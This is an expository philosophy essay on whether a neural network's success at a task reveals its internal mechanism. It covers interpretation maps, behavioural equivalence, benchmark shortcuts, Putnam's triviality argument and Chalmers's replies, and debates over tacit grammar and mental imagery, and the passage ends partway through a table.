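# What a neural network's success at a task shows about its mechanism

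## From performing a task to having a mechanism: the inference and its terms

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples. A training procedure gradually adjusts a large set of numbers until the network's outputs match the right answers. The resulting method is encoded in those numbers, not written by a programmer. Such networks now translate text, label photographs and do arithmetic. Machine-learning researchers want to know how a network gets its answers as well as whether they are right, and so do the psychologists and neuroscientists who use networks as models of the mind.

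A common argument goes from the answers to the method:

- A network N performs a task T.
- A mechanism M would perform T.
- So N has M.

A *task* is a function from questions to correct answers, and it does not specify how to find those answers. A *mechanism* is the parts, states and causal steps by which a system gets from input to output. The conclusion is therefore about the inside of the network, but one can establish both premises without examining the network's internals.

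Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, define a deep network as one with more than two layers of units, in which each unit sums the outputs of upstream units and usually applies a nonlinear transformation to the sum. In the standard case, the sum is weighted. If the upstream units have the values a₁, a₂ and so on, the new unit has the value f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b), where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and f is a fixed function such as "replace negative numbers with zero". A unit's value on a given input is its *activation*. The activations of a layer between input and output form an unlabelled list of numbers called a *hidden state*.

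### When a system performs a task

Even the first premise needs care, because tasks like addition are about numbers, and a physical device contains no numbers. In *Interpretational Semantics*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1989) used an adding machine to work through this problem. The user presses a sequence of buttons (clear, first number, plus, second number, equals) and the machine shows a display. Button presses and displays are physical events, so the machine literally *satisfies* a function g from button sequences to displays. It *instantiates* addition because the presses can be read as two numbers and the display as a number that is their sum. If I is that reading, Cummins's condition is that g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

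The same condition, for any network and any task, is

I_out(N(x)) = T(I_in(x)) for every x.

Here x is an input to the network and N(x) is its output. I_in maps the input to a question and I_out maps the output to an answer, and together they make up the *interpretation map*. Suppose someone presses the keys for 2 + 3 on a calculator and the display shows "5". We can get the answer by running the machine and reading the display, or by reading the keys as the pair (2, 3) and adding. Success means that both methods give the same answer for all inputs. (Real tests cover a sample of inputs, and a score of 97% means that the answers matched on 97% of the sample.) The equation depends only on which output the network gives for each input, so any other device with the same outputs would also satisfy it.

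Whether a machine adds does not depend on the everyday meaning of its symbols. Cummins imagines a machine with mislabelled buttons and crossed display wires. It still adds, but its user has to work out which display stands for which number, as an archaeologist would with an unfamiliar calculator.

This freedom has limits. Suppose someone says that the adding machine also multiplies, on a suitable reading of its display. After 2 + 2 the display shows "4", which is right for 2 × 2. After 1 + 3 it shows "4" again, but now the reader must take it to mean 3. To keep this up, the reader must ignore the display and work out the product from the buttons, so the reader is doing the multiplying. Cummins's rule of thumb is that "the system has to do the work, not the interpretation function". He admits that he cannot turn this into a definition. Banning difficult readings would be too strict, since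 an adding machine that works in base 3 really does add, even if most people find it laborious to convert the numbers. Banning calculation within the interpretation function is easy to get around, because one can do the calculation beforehand and store the results in a table.

### One gate, two tasks

Which task a device performs can also depend on which honest map is used. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes an electrical gate with two inputs and one output, each of which is always either low (0.2–0.7 volts) or high (1.0–1.5 volts). The first column below gives the gate's whole behaviour. The other two translate it into 1s and 0s, where 1 stands for "true".

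| Voltages: inputs → output | High read as 1 | Low read as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| low, low → low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high → low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low → low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high → high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In the middle column, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. In the last column, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR. The voltages give no reason to prefer either column. This ambiguity is common but not universal, since a gate that computes NOT still computes NOT after the swap.

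Fresco and colleagues conclude that a scientist who finds that some group of brain cells fits a function f needs to take an extra step, because the same cells may fit a different function g just as well. Only further facts, for instance about neighbouring cells, can show which function explains the animal's behaviour.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of fact outside a device settles which function it computes. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir imagines a gate that connects touch sensors to a mechanical arm and whose output is high whenever either input is high. If the sensors send a high voltage on contact, the output is high when something touches the left side or the right, and OR explains the arm's movement. If they send a low voltage on contact, the output is low only when something touches both sides, and AND explains it. Shagrir holds that what the voltages represent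 settles which function the gate computes. Frances Egan, whose 2025 book on mental representation Shagrir was discussing, replied in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the relevant outside facts are plain causal ones about how the sensors' voltages affect behaviour, and that talk of representing is a gloss on them.

This ambiguity rarely causes trouble for a trained network's outputs. The developers decide in advance which output unit stands for "cat" and train the network accordingly, but nobody makes such a decision for the hidden states.

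### Levels of description

Claims about a network can be true at one level of description and false or untested at another. The usual scheme of levels comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with a cash register. At the level of the task (Marr's "computational" level), the register adds. At the level of the *algorithm*, a step-by-step procedure with intermediate values, it might hold numbers in decimal form, start with the rightmost digits and carry to the next column, or it might work in binary. At the physical level, it is made of gears or silicon. *Implementation* is the relation between a physical system or network and an algorithm it actually carries out.

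He and colleagues give matching examples for a language model, a network that produces text. "It completes sentences grammatically" is a claim about the task. "It finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and picks the verb form to match" is a claim about the algorithm. Identifying the units that encode singular and plural is a claim about implementation.

Neural networks are unusual in that little about their lowest level is hidden. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers have the weights and can calculate every activation exactly. But researchers lack the algorithm, and the argument from success is meant to supply it without anyone having to look for it in the weights.

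### Same answers, different steps

Two systems are *behaviourally equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever happens inside. Philosophers of cognitive science, among them Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, call this weak equivalence and contrast it with strong equivalence. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller defines two procedures as strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and their intermediate states pair off one to one, so that whenever one procedure goes from one state to another, the other goes between the matching states.

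Buller takes an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One procedure that does this is

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

Another formula has the same long product but ends in + (2n − n). The two give the same output for every number, but a machine running the second doubles n and then subtracts n, while a machine running the first does neither.

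Does the difference matter? Flanagan was inclined to let both procedures count as good explanations of the computer. Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about which states the machine passes through, so at most one can be true of it. I̶f̶ 

all one wants is the next output, either will do. The difference shows when something breaks: a fault in the doubling step would ruin the answers of one machine and leave the other untouched.

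Ned Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* gives a more natural pair, two calculators that multiply decimal numbers. One converts the numbers to binary, multiplies them, and converts the result back, while the other works in decimal throughout. Block also describes an extreme case, a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person could type in an hour's conversation. The machine would be far too big to build, but if it existed, it would converse as well as a human being only by looking up stored replies.

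Ayonrinde and Jaburi make much the same distinction for explanations of networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the network's outputs. They call it explanatorily faithful only if it also yields intermediate values that closely match the network's activations at each layer.

### Two clocks and a grammar test

These examples illustrate *multiple realisability*, the fact that different mechanisms can carry out the same function or the same algorithm. It became a point of dispute in 2023, after the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, replied with an illustration from Guest and Martin. Two clocks look identical and show the same time, but only one is digital. Someone who has opened only the digital clock would be wrong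 to conclude that the other is digital too.

The clocks are a toy case, but Kodner and colleagues describe a rival mechanism that could plausibly turn up in a network. BLiMP is a widely used set of sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Some of the pairs test whether the verb agrees with its subject, and success on them is supposed to show that a model follows the hierarchical structure of sentences. In two thirds of these pairs, the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, another noun comes between them, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", but the subject is still the first noun in the sentence. A model that followed the rule "agree with the leftmost noun" would therefore score 100% without following hierarchical structure. Kodner and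 colleagues note that this does not show that models use the shortcut. We cannot determine from the score whether they do.

This is *underdetermination*, where the available evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations equally well. More evidence of the same kind sometimes resolves it. For example, the leftmost-noun rule wrongly picks "admire" in "the senators whom the niece admires", so sentences like this one would distinguish it from the correct rule. Flanagan's computer gives one case that more evidence can resolve and one that it can't. On the inputs 1 to 5, the rule "return the number you were given" fits as well as the long formula, but the input 6 rules it out. No input can distinguish adding n from adding (2n − n).

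### What success is evidence for

Taken as a deduction, the argument from success is invalid. It has the form "if N has M, then N succeeds; N succeeds; so N has M", which is affirming the consequent, and the clocks are a counterexample. Guest and Martin find this pattern in neuroscience, where researchers infer from a match between a network and brain data that the network does what the brain does. They observe that researchers seldom draw the valid inference, from failure to the absence of M. When changes to a picture too small for people to see make a network classify a panda as a gibbon, researchers usually adjust the network or its training. That can be reasonable, since a system may have the right mechanism and still make mistakes. But anyone who excuses failures in this way should be correspondingly more reluctant to count successes as proof.

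Few scientists mean the argument as a deduction anyway. A more charitable reading makes it an inference to the best explanation: N has M because M accounts for the success better than the alternatives do. How strong this is depends on how much worse the alternatives predict the data. In Bayesian terms, for a rival mechanism R,

odds of M against R after the test = odds before the test × P(result given M) / P(result given R).

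Suppose a network correctly answers ten BLiMP-style two-way questions about verb agreement. It may be finding the subject of each sentence (mechanism M), following the leftmost noun, or guessing. The starting probabilities in this example are invented.

| What the network does | Before the test | Chance of ten right answers | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the subject (M) | 20% | 1 | 49.9% |
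| Follows the leftmost noun | 20% | 1 | 49.9% |
| Guesses | 60% | 1/1024 | 0.1% |

The test nearly rules out guessing and raises the probability of M from 20% to almost 50%. But M and the leftmost-noun rule were equally probable before the test and remain so after it, and a thousand more questions of the same kind would not change that. Such evidence therefore cannot raise the probability of M above 50%. If the leftmost-noun rule had started out four times as probable as M, the limit would be 20%.

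Suppose we add two questions on which the mechanisms disagree. To allow for slips, we assume that a network that finds the subject answers each one correctly 95% of the time, and a network that follows the leftmost noun only 5% of the time. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of M by 19, so two raise the odds from even to 361 to 1. Buller makes the same point in a definition, which counts data as relevant to a choice between theories only if they favour at least one of the theories over another.

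When rival algorithms give the same output for every input, no test question can tell them apart, so the evidence has to come from the steps between input and output. Buller warns against choosing the simpler algorithm instead, citing a 1966 memory experiment. Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and asked whether it had been on the list. A search that stops at the match and one that always runs to the end of the list give identical answers, and stopping is more efficient. Yet reaction times rose with the length of the list and did not depend on the digit's position in it, which suggests that people searched the whole list even after finding a match.

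Networks offer more evidence than reaction times, since a researcher can record any activation and even overwrite it mid-calculation. The researcher still needs an *alignment map* to connect the activations with an algorithm. This is a rule for interpreting the network's internal states as the algorithm's intermediate values. Cummins's multiplication trick is a danger here too, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam could argue that even a rock runs any program if there are no limits on the map.

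## Putnam's rock: whether any object can be said to run any program

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam gave a proof that a rock runs every program of a certain simple kind. His target was *functionalism*, a theory of mind he had once defended. Functionalists hold that to have a mind is to have inner states with the right causal relations to each other and to inputs and outputs, and many of them describe those relations as a program. If rocks run every program, running the right one cannot be enough for a mind. The proof also matters for neural networks, because to say that a network runs an algorithm is also to say that its physical states map onto the states of a program.

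### Seven minutes in the life of a rock

The programs in the proof are *finite-state automata*, abstract machines with a finite list of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. Putnam's example has no inputs or outputs and alternates between two states, A and B.

The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the construction for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

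1. Divide the time into seven one-minute intervals.
2. Let s₁ stand for all the exact physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ for those of the second minute, and so on up to s₇.
3. Define a new state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and a new state b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
4. Map a to A and b to B.

Putnam's argument works only if the rock never returns to exactly the same total state. He reasoned that it never does, because electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from natural clocks reaches every ordinary object.

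| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's physical state | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Two-state automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Three-state automaton | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |

Any other automaton would also work. The bottom row, for example, shows the same seven minutes interpreted as a run of a machine that cycles through three states.

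As in Cummins's multiplication trick, someone has to work out the automaton's run before using it to label the rock's minutes. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" isn't a real physical state, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

Putnam was not the first to argue this way. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), traces the idea to Ian Hinckfuss, who pointed out in the 1970s that a bucket of water in the sun could have the functional organisation of a human being, given a suitable grouping of its states. In 1992, John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He wrote that some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the word processor WordStar, so the wall is running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running any program. He concluded that computation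 is not an intrinsic feature of the world and that observers assign it. Searle gave no proof, but Jack Copeland proved a version of the claim in 1996, assuming that the program's storage registers can occupy different parts of the object at different times. Copeland took this as a reason to reject Searle's notion of implementation. Searle allowed that a tighter definition of computation might rule out such cases.

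### The same behaviour, every program

Putnam's second result is about systems with inputs and outputs, which include neural networks. He accepted that we can't label inputs and outputs as freely as inner states, so a rock no longer qualifies, because it lacks the right input-output behaviour. But a system that has the right behaviour still passes through a series of inner states, which we can group and label as before. Putnam concluded that any such system realises every automaton with the same input-output behaviour.

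Suppose a calculator receives 27 + 15, passes through three physical states, and shows 42. We can read those states as the steps of column addition or as the steps of a rounding method.

| Physical state | Column addition | Rounding |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 7 + 5 = 12 | 15 − 3 = 12 |
| p₂ | write 2, carry 1 | 27 + 3 = 30 |
| p₃ | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 30 + 12 = 42 |

Both readings end in the right answer. If one method had more steps, we could divide the time into more intervals. So, by Putnam's standard, the calculator uses both methods, along with every other method of adding 27 and 15.

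Chalmers gives a more extreme pair of automata. One outputs zero whatever number it receives, while the other exhaustively tests whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. Their behaviour is identical, so if Putnam is right, anything that realises the first also realises the second. But most devices that simply output zero presumably contain nothing like a test for primes.

Putnam concluded that "'functionalism', if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!" Behaviourists hold that having a mental state is only being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists thought they had improved on this by describing what happens inside. If anything with the right behaviour has every inner organisation that could produce it, then describing the inner organisation adds nothing to describing the behaviour.

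On Putnam's notion of realisation, the argument from success becomes valid whenever the mechanism M is an automaton, because any network that succeeds has M. But the network also has every rival of M with the same behaviour, so we can no longer learn how it works from the fact that it has M. Block's two calculators, one binary and one decimal, would each be doing both kinds of arithmetic, and the distinction between weak and strong equivalence would disappear.

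### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that Putnam's map covers only what actually happened. A system runs an automaton only if, for every rule P → Q, being in a physical state that maps to P *would* cause it to enter one that maps to Q. The rock fails this test in two ways.

One failure is that a change in the environment, such as a cloud covering the sun at 12:03, might have put the rock in a physical state that belongs to neither a nor b. Putnam had argued that the transition from a to b is causal, because a being with unlimited mathematical ability could calculate the rock's next state from its present state, the laws of nature and the conditions at its boundary. But the calculation uses boundary conditions from the *next* minute. Chalmers replies that this is hardly more interesting than fixing the rock's next state directly and then noting that it is fixed.

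Putnam's map also leaves out rules that the run doesn't use. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, with the rules C → D and D → C. A run that starts in A never reaches them, so the map doesn't assign them any physical state. The rock therefore matches only a *trace* of the automaton, the list of states from one run, and many different automata can produce the same trace.

Putnam anticipated an objection from counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. He thought such claims depended on vague judgements about which possible situations are most similar to the actual one. Chalmers answers that his own requirement involves no such judgement, because it covers all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in the given state, just as the law of gravity covers all bodies with mass.

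### A clock, a dial and a video camera

Having made the objection, Chalmers shows how little it takes to get around it. Give the rock a *clock*, a part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever the weather, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it in. (A movable mark on the rock would do for a dial.) The four-state automaton then has this map:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
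|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

If the dial were at 2 and the clock at 2, the automaton would be in state D, and the next tick would take it to C, as the rule requires. That is true even if nobody ever turns the dial. With enough dial positions, and a clock that never runs out of states, the same method works for every automaton without inputs.

Chalmers doesn't think this threatens the idea that minds are computational. An automaton without inputs can only follow one fixed sequence of states, so it was never a plausible description of a mind. An automaton with inputs can follow different sequences depending on what it receives. A rock with a clock and a dial would go through the same states whatever inputs it received, so it can't run such an automaton.

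There is a way around this too. Chalmers defines an *input memory* as a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as by listing them. For each sequence, we work out which state the automaton would be in and label the corresponding memory state with it. All the counterfactuals are then true. A system with the right behaviour, an input memory and a dial runs every automaton with that behaviour, so the device that always outputs zero runs the prime tester after all. Chalmers says that functionalism "still almost reduces to behaviorism" for people who carry a video camera and a dial.

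A neural network can have something like an input memory without any added part. If every input produces a different hidden state, the hidden state is in effect a record of the input. We can then write a table that translates each hidden state into whatever intermediate value an algorithm requires at that point. The table will be correct for every input, even if the network never calculates those values. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a recent theorem about neural networks as an even stronger triviality argument than those of Putnam and Searle.

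### States with parts

Chalmers's remedy is to use a different kind of automaton, the *combinatorial state automaton*. Each of its states has several parts, and rules determine each part's next value from the earlier values of the parts. To run such an automaton, a system must keep each part in a separate physical region and must follow the rules for every combination of values, including those that never occur.

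This separates the two readings of the calculator. Column addition uses a carry, so a calculator that adds this way must store the carry in some region. If we change that region from "carry 1" to "carry 0" after the calculator adds 7 and 5, and change nothing else, the display should show 32. We would not expect to find such a region in a calculator that uses rounding. The table of labels for p₁, p₂ and p₃ fitted both methods because we did not require it to predict the effect of changing one part on its own.

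Chalmers shows that an object can't be made to run an automaton with several parts simply by giving each part its own input memory. If each part records only its own history, its next value can't depend on the other parts in the way the rules require. Each part must instead copy the entire previous state of all the parts. With three parts, the system then triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it has grown by a factor of 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Chalmers concludes that no such system is practically possible, though he finds it troubling that one is even logically possible.

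The explosion gives much less protection against short programs, since three parts over three steps need to grow only 27-fold. For such programs, more depends on what counts as a separate part and which physical states may share a label.

### What is still in dispute

Chalmers admits that "one region per part" may be too strict, since computers with virtual memory move a value from place to place as space becomes free and still run their programs. But dropping the condition would allow maps that define each "part" by an arbitrary pattern across the whole system. The requirement for parts would then rule nothing out, and the earlier argument would succeed again.

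Critics have also asked for limits on how physical states are grouped. Peter Godfrey-Smith holds that the physical states behind one label should resemble each other, and Matthias Scheutz wants an established physical theory, such as circuit theory, to supply the groups in advance. Chalmers has suggested that the states should be natural or that a uniform causal mechanism should underlie each rule, but concedes that he doesn't know how to make either idea precise.

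Shagrir thinks Chalmers has shifted the burden of proof to anyone who still says that rocks run every program. They need a new proof that respects the added conditions, and in 2022 Shagrir knew of none. A weaker kind of triviality survives, because every object runs some automaton, even if only one with a single state. Shagrir finds this harmless, because a laptop still runs programs that a rock doesn't. He also agrees with Mark Sprevak, who surveyed the triviality arguments in 2018, that the weaker results usefully constrain any account of computation.

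Each stricter account of implementation has a drawback, and philosophers disagree about which drawback to accept. Four accounts have been especially prominent.

### Causal structure

On Chalmers's account, a system runs a program when its causal structure mirrors the program's formal structure. This definition doesn't depend on meaning, purpose or material. Replacing a brain's neurons with silicon chips that interact in the same way would therefore preserve its computations. Digestion, by contrast, also depends on chemistry, so a stomach rebuilt from metal parts with the same causal pattern would not digest food.

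Shagrir objects that causal structure isn't enough for computation. His example is a network that solves the n-queens puzzle, which involves placing n queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The network reaches a solution by settling into a stable pattern. Physicists developed this type of network with mathematics from the study of spin glasses, which are magnetic systems with a similar pattern of interactions. A spin glass can have the same abstract causal structure as the network, yet scientists describe only the network as computing.

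This objection has limited force here. If the magnet and the network go through matching causal steps, a description of those steps is true of both, whether or not we call the magnet a computer. Shagrir argues in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that a single system can satisfy Chalmers's conditions for several different complex automata at once, which is a bigger problem for anyone looking for *the* algorithm behind a network's success. Evidence that a network runs one algorithm would then not show that it runs no other.

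### A mechanism with a function

Gualtiero Piccinini adds the requirement that a computing system have a purpose. In his account, it is a mechanism whose function is to process *vehicles* (variables or their values, such as a string of digits) according to a rule. A function in this sense is a regular contribution to an organism's goals. The heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping helps the organism survive, so only pumping is its function. Rocks and planets have no such function, so on this account they don't compute. The account also explains why a calculator that shows 43 for 27 + 15 has made a mistake, since it has failed to perform its function.

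The vehicles must be *medium-independent*, which means that any material with enough distinguishable states could serve as the vehicles. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, repeats Piccinini's contrast between a mousetrap and a device that raises one number to the power of another. A mousetrap can use springs or lasers, but it has to act on a mouse, whereas the other device can use any medium that can represent the numbers.

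Fuentes defends the account against several groups of critics. Corey Maley doubts that medium-independence can separate computers from everything else, since a cylinder lock responds only to the pattern of a key's shape and so seems to be medium-independent too. Shagrir and Dimitri Coelho Mollo grant that facts about mechanisms can identify a device's parts, but deny that those facts settle which computation the parts perform. For example, the same gate computes AND or OR depending on how one reads its voltages. A device's purpose doesn't obviously settle its inner steps either, since people want right answers from a calculator whether it works in binary or decimal. Piccinini would have to settle the matter by looking at the components and what each contributes, which is the investigation that the argument from success is meant to make unnecessary.

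### Representation

Shagrir and Sprevak, among others, favour a semantic account, which requires a computing system's states to represent something. Unlike the magnet's states, the n-queens network's states represent where the queens are. On this account, a rock runs no program because its states represent nothing. Michael Rescorla defends a related view that running a program requires the right representational properties in many of the cases that matter to cognitive science. In *Computational Implementation* (2016), he treats physical realisation as a basic concept which, like *cause* or *knowledge*, can be clarified without being defined in other terms, so he doesn't use content to define it.

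It is difficult to say what gives an inner state its content without first assuming the program. The user can often decide what the inputs and outputs represent. For the states in between, Geiger and colleagues note that many philosophers derive content from causal role. On this view, a state represents something if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. A state of the calculator would then represent a carry because the calculator sets it when a column reaches ten and uses it in the next column. But this description already assumes that the calculator does column addition. If loose maps produce too many algorithms, they will also produce too many representations. The semantic account can avoid this only if something other than the proposed algorithm fixes the content.

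### Usefulness in explanation

Andrew Richmond, in *How Computation Explains* (2022), thinks the search for a definition is unnecessary. Scientists often use tools from other fields. They have modelled traffic jams with the equations of fluid flow, and hospital teams have borrowed from Formula 1 pit crews to improve the handover of patients after surgery. We can understand why that helped without a theory on which patients count as racing cars. Richmond thinks the same is true of computational models of the brain. In his view, they help because computer science has good ways of describing steps, hierarchies and efficiency, and they succeed when they correctly describe the causes of behaviour.

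Frances Egan's view is close to this, although she holds that some physical systems do literally compute. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* she describes a computational model as a compact account of the causal organisation behind an ability, given by mapping physical states to a mathematical function. In David Marr's theory of vision, for example, the function takes light intensities across an image and gives their rate of change, which helps to locate edges. Richmond reports that Egan regards such a mapping as only a necessary condition for a successful explanation. Many philosophers, however, have read her as saying that the mapping is all there is to computing.

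Richmond argues that a usefulness test does not let us say that a rock adds, because what scientists already know limits what a model can mean. A neuroscientist who said her model of memory was right because the brain had *some* mapping to it would be "laughed out of the lab meeting". If she instead proposed that the strengths of connections between neurons correspond to certain terms in her model, other scientists could challenge her on whether those strengths play the required role in memory. Coelho Mollo raises a different worry, that whether something computes should not depend on anyone's interests. Richmond avoids this worry by making no claim about which things are computers.

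Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, reaches a similar conclusion without rejecting Putnam's. Even if everything runs every program under some map, a particular claim can still be far from trivial, relative to a way of regarding the system that the context makes salient. For example, "this calculator carries" is easy to refute once we agree which region is supposed to hold the carry.

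Researchers studying a neural network usually begin with little independent evidence about what a hidden state is for, so they need something to replace the neuroscientist's background knowledge. Geiger and colleagues suggest using new cases. They accept a liberal definition of implementation, under which a great many claims are true, but add that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried. Putnam's map makes no such predictions, because it labels the rock's states only up to 12:07 and someone would have to observe the rock's later states before extending it.

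## People who answer alike: grammar rules and mental images

Unlike researchers who study neural networks, linguists and psychologists in the 1970s had little evidence except what people said, how long they took and what mistakes they made. In two of their disputes, rival accounts of the mind fitted the same behaviour. One was about the rules of grammar, and the other about the pictures people seem to see when they imagine something.

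### Rules that fit and rules that guide

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that *fits* a rule from behaviour that the rule *guides*. Behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule describes it correctly. A rule guides behaviour only if it is among the behaviour's causes, and Quine added that the person must know the rule and be able to state it. A Danish schoolchild who has memorised the rules of English grammar may use them to build a sentence. A native speaker's sentences fit the same rules, but few native speakers could state them.

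Linguists who followed Noam Chomsky thought that rules guide native speakers too, in some weaker sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains that this is usually called *tacit knowledge*, since speakers can rarely say what they know. Quine saw a difficulty, because two grammars can be *extensionally equivalent*, meaning that they allow exactly the same sentences. One might build "the old dog" by joining "the" to "old dog", and another by joining "the old" to "dog". A speaker who accepts all the right sentences fits both grammars, so what would make it true that the speaker uses only one? Quine didn't rule out an answer, but he wanted it to involve something observable besides which sentences the speaker accepts.

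Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, sides with Chomsky, arguing that a claim can be definite before anyone knows how to test it. But he thinks people who say a speaker "has" a set of rules may mean different things. They may mean only that the rules as a whole predict the right sentences. Or they may mean that each rule corresponds to something separate inside the speaker, in which case 40 rules and an equivalent set of 30 describe two different physical systems. Evidence for this stronger claim could come from people who gain or lose rules one at a time, as happens with traffic rules. Pylyshyn reserves "explicit" for a still stronger claim, that even the symbols in a written rule correspond to distinct properties of the system. For example, the human visual system behaves as if it assumed that light usually comes from above, but he says nobody believes it uses an explicit statement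 of that assumption.

### A language of 100 sentences

Gareth Evans (1981), in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, used a very small language to work out what evidence for separate rules would be like. It has ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. A sentence is one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. Since *a* stands for John and *F* for being bald, *Fa* means that John is bald. A speaker could know the language in either of two ways:

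- through 100 separate axioms, each of which gives the meaning of one whole sentence;
- through 21 axioms, of which ten say whom the names stand for, ten say what the predicates mean, and one says how to combine a name with a predicate.

Each sentence has the same meaning under both sets of axioms, so a comprehension test can't show which set a speaker uses. Evans looked instead at how speakers learn and forget. Suppose someone learns ten sentences that together use every name and every predicate once: *Fa*, *Gb*, *Hc* and so on. A speaker with the 21 axioms who has worked out which part of each meaning goes with which letter could understand the other 90 sentences without further teaching, while a speaker with the 100 axioms would have to learn those 90 one by one.

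Similarly, a speaker with the 21 axioms who forgets whom *a* stands for loses ten sentences at once, and relearning any one of them should bring back the other nine. A speaker with the 100 axioms can lose each one separately. If ten were lost at random, the chance that all ten sentences shared a name or a predicate would be about 1 in 870 billion.

Neither kind of evidence is conclusive on its own. A clever learner could work out ten meanings from one clue and then store ten separate axioms, so the pattern of learning may reflect how the speaker acquired the axioms and not how the speaker uses them now. Losses need not be random either, even with 100 separate axioms. If memory held them in a grid, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate, a small injury could wipe out a whole row. Still, someone who defends the 100 axioms has to assume both the clever learner and the grid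 to explain results that we would expect from the 21 axioms without either assumption.

In 1987 the philosopher Martin Davies put the test in terms of causes. Proving what *Fa*, *Ga* and *Ha* mean from the 21 axioms requires the axiom for *a* each time. Davies required that wherever several proofs share an axiom, a single state of the speaker must be part of the causal explanation of why the speaker understands each of the corresponding sentences. The grid fails this test even if injuries destroy it row by row, because its owner uses separate entries to understand *Fa* and *Ga*. Suppose we could alter the speaker's internal states so that *a* stood for Harry instead of John. One change to a shared state would alter how the speaker understands all ten sentences containing *a*, whereas the grid would need ten changes.

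This provides the observable difference Quine asked for without requiring speakers to be able to state the axioms. The test identifies which sentences depend on a common state, but two speakers could pass it in the same way even if one stored the fact about *a* as something like a sentence and the other as something like a picture.

### Pictures or descriptions

The second dispute was about the format of such inner states. When people imagine their living room, many report something like seeing it. The two sides disagreed about what underlies this experience, though hardly anyone denied the experience itself. Imagery theorists held that people store visual information in a spatial form, separate from the form they use for words. Their opponents held that people store both visual and verbal information as *propositions*, abstract statements that can be true or false, such as ABOVE(lamp, table).

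The imagery theorists relied on response times. In 1973 Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people tilted letters, some of them mirror images, and asked which were normal. People took longer when the letter was further from upright, as if they had to turn an image of it first. A few years later Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues timed people as they scanned a mental image from one place to another, and found that longer imagined distances took more time. The textbook chapter *Theories of Mental Representation* treats the scanning experiments as a test between the two views.

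The psychologist John Anderson had helped to develop a propositional theory himself. Yet Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, concluded that behaviour could not decide the matter for either side. His starting point was that a format predicts nothing until someone says what processes operate on it. He divided these processes into three kinds. Encoding E turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, a transformation T turns one representation into another, and decoding D turns a representation into a response. With a single transformation, the response is

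R = D(T(E(S))).

Now let f be a function that translates every representation into a different format. It must be one-to-one, so that no two representations receive the same translation, and its inverse f⁻¹, which translates back, must be computable. A rival model can then use

E\* = f E, T\* = f T f⁻¹, D\* = D f⁻¹,

where the function on the right acts first. So T\* translates back into the old format, does what T did, and translates into the new format again. Putting the three together gives

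D\* T\* E\* = D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E = D T E,

because f⁻¹ undoes f wherever they meet. The rival gives the same response to every stimulus. Adding more transformations makes no difference, since the translations between them cancel too.

A square is divided into four cells, one of which is marked. The task is to say where the mark will be after two quarter turns clockwise. The first model stores a picture, a two-by-two grid of dots, and turns it. The second model assigns numbers to the cells, clockwise from 0 at the top left, and stores only the number of the marked cell.

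| Step | Picture model | Number model |
|---|---|---|
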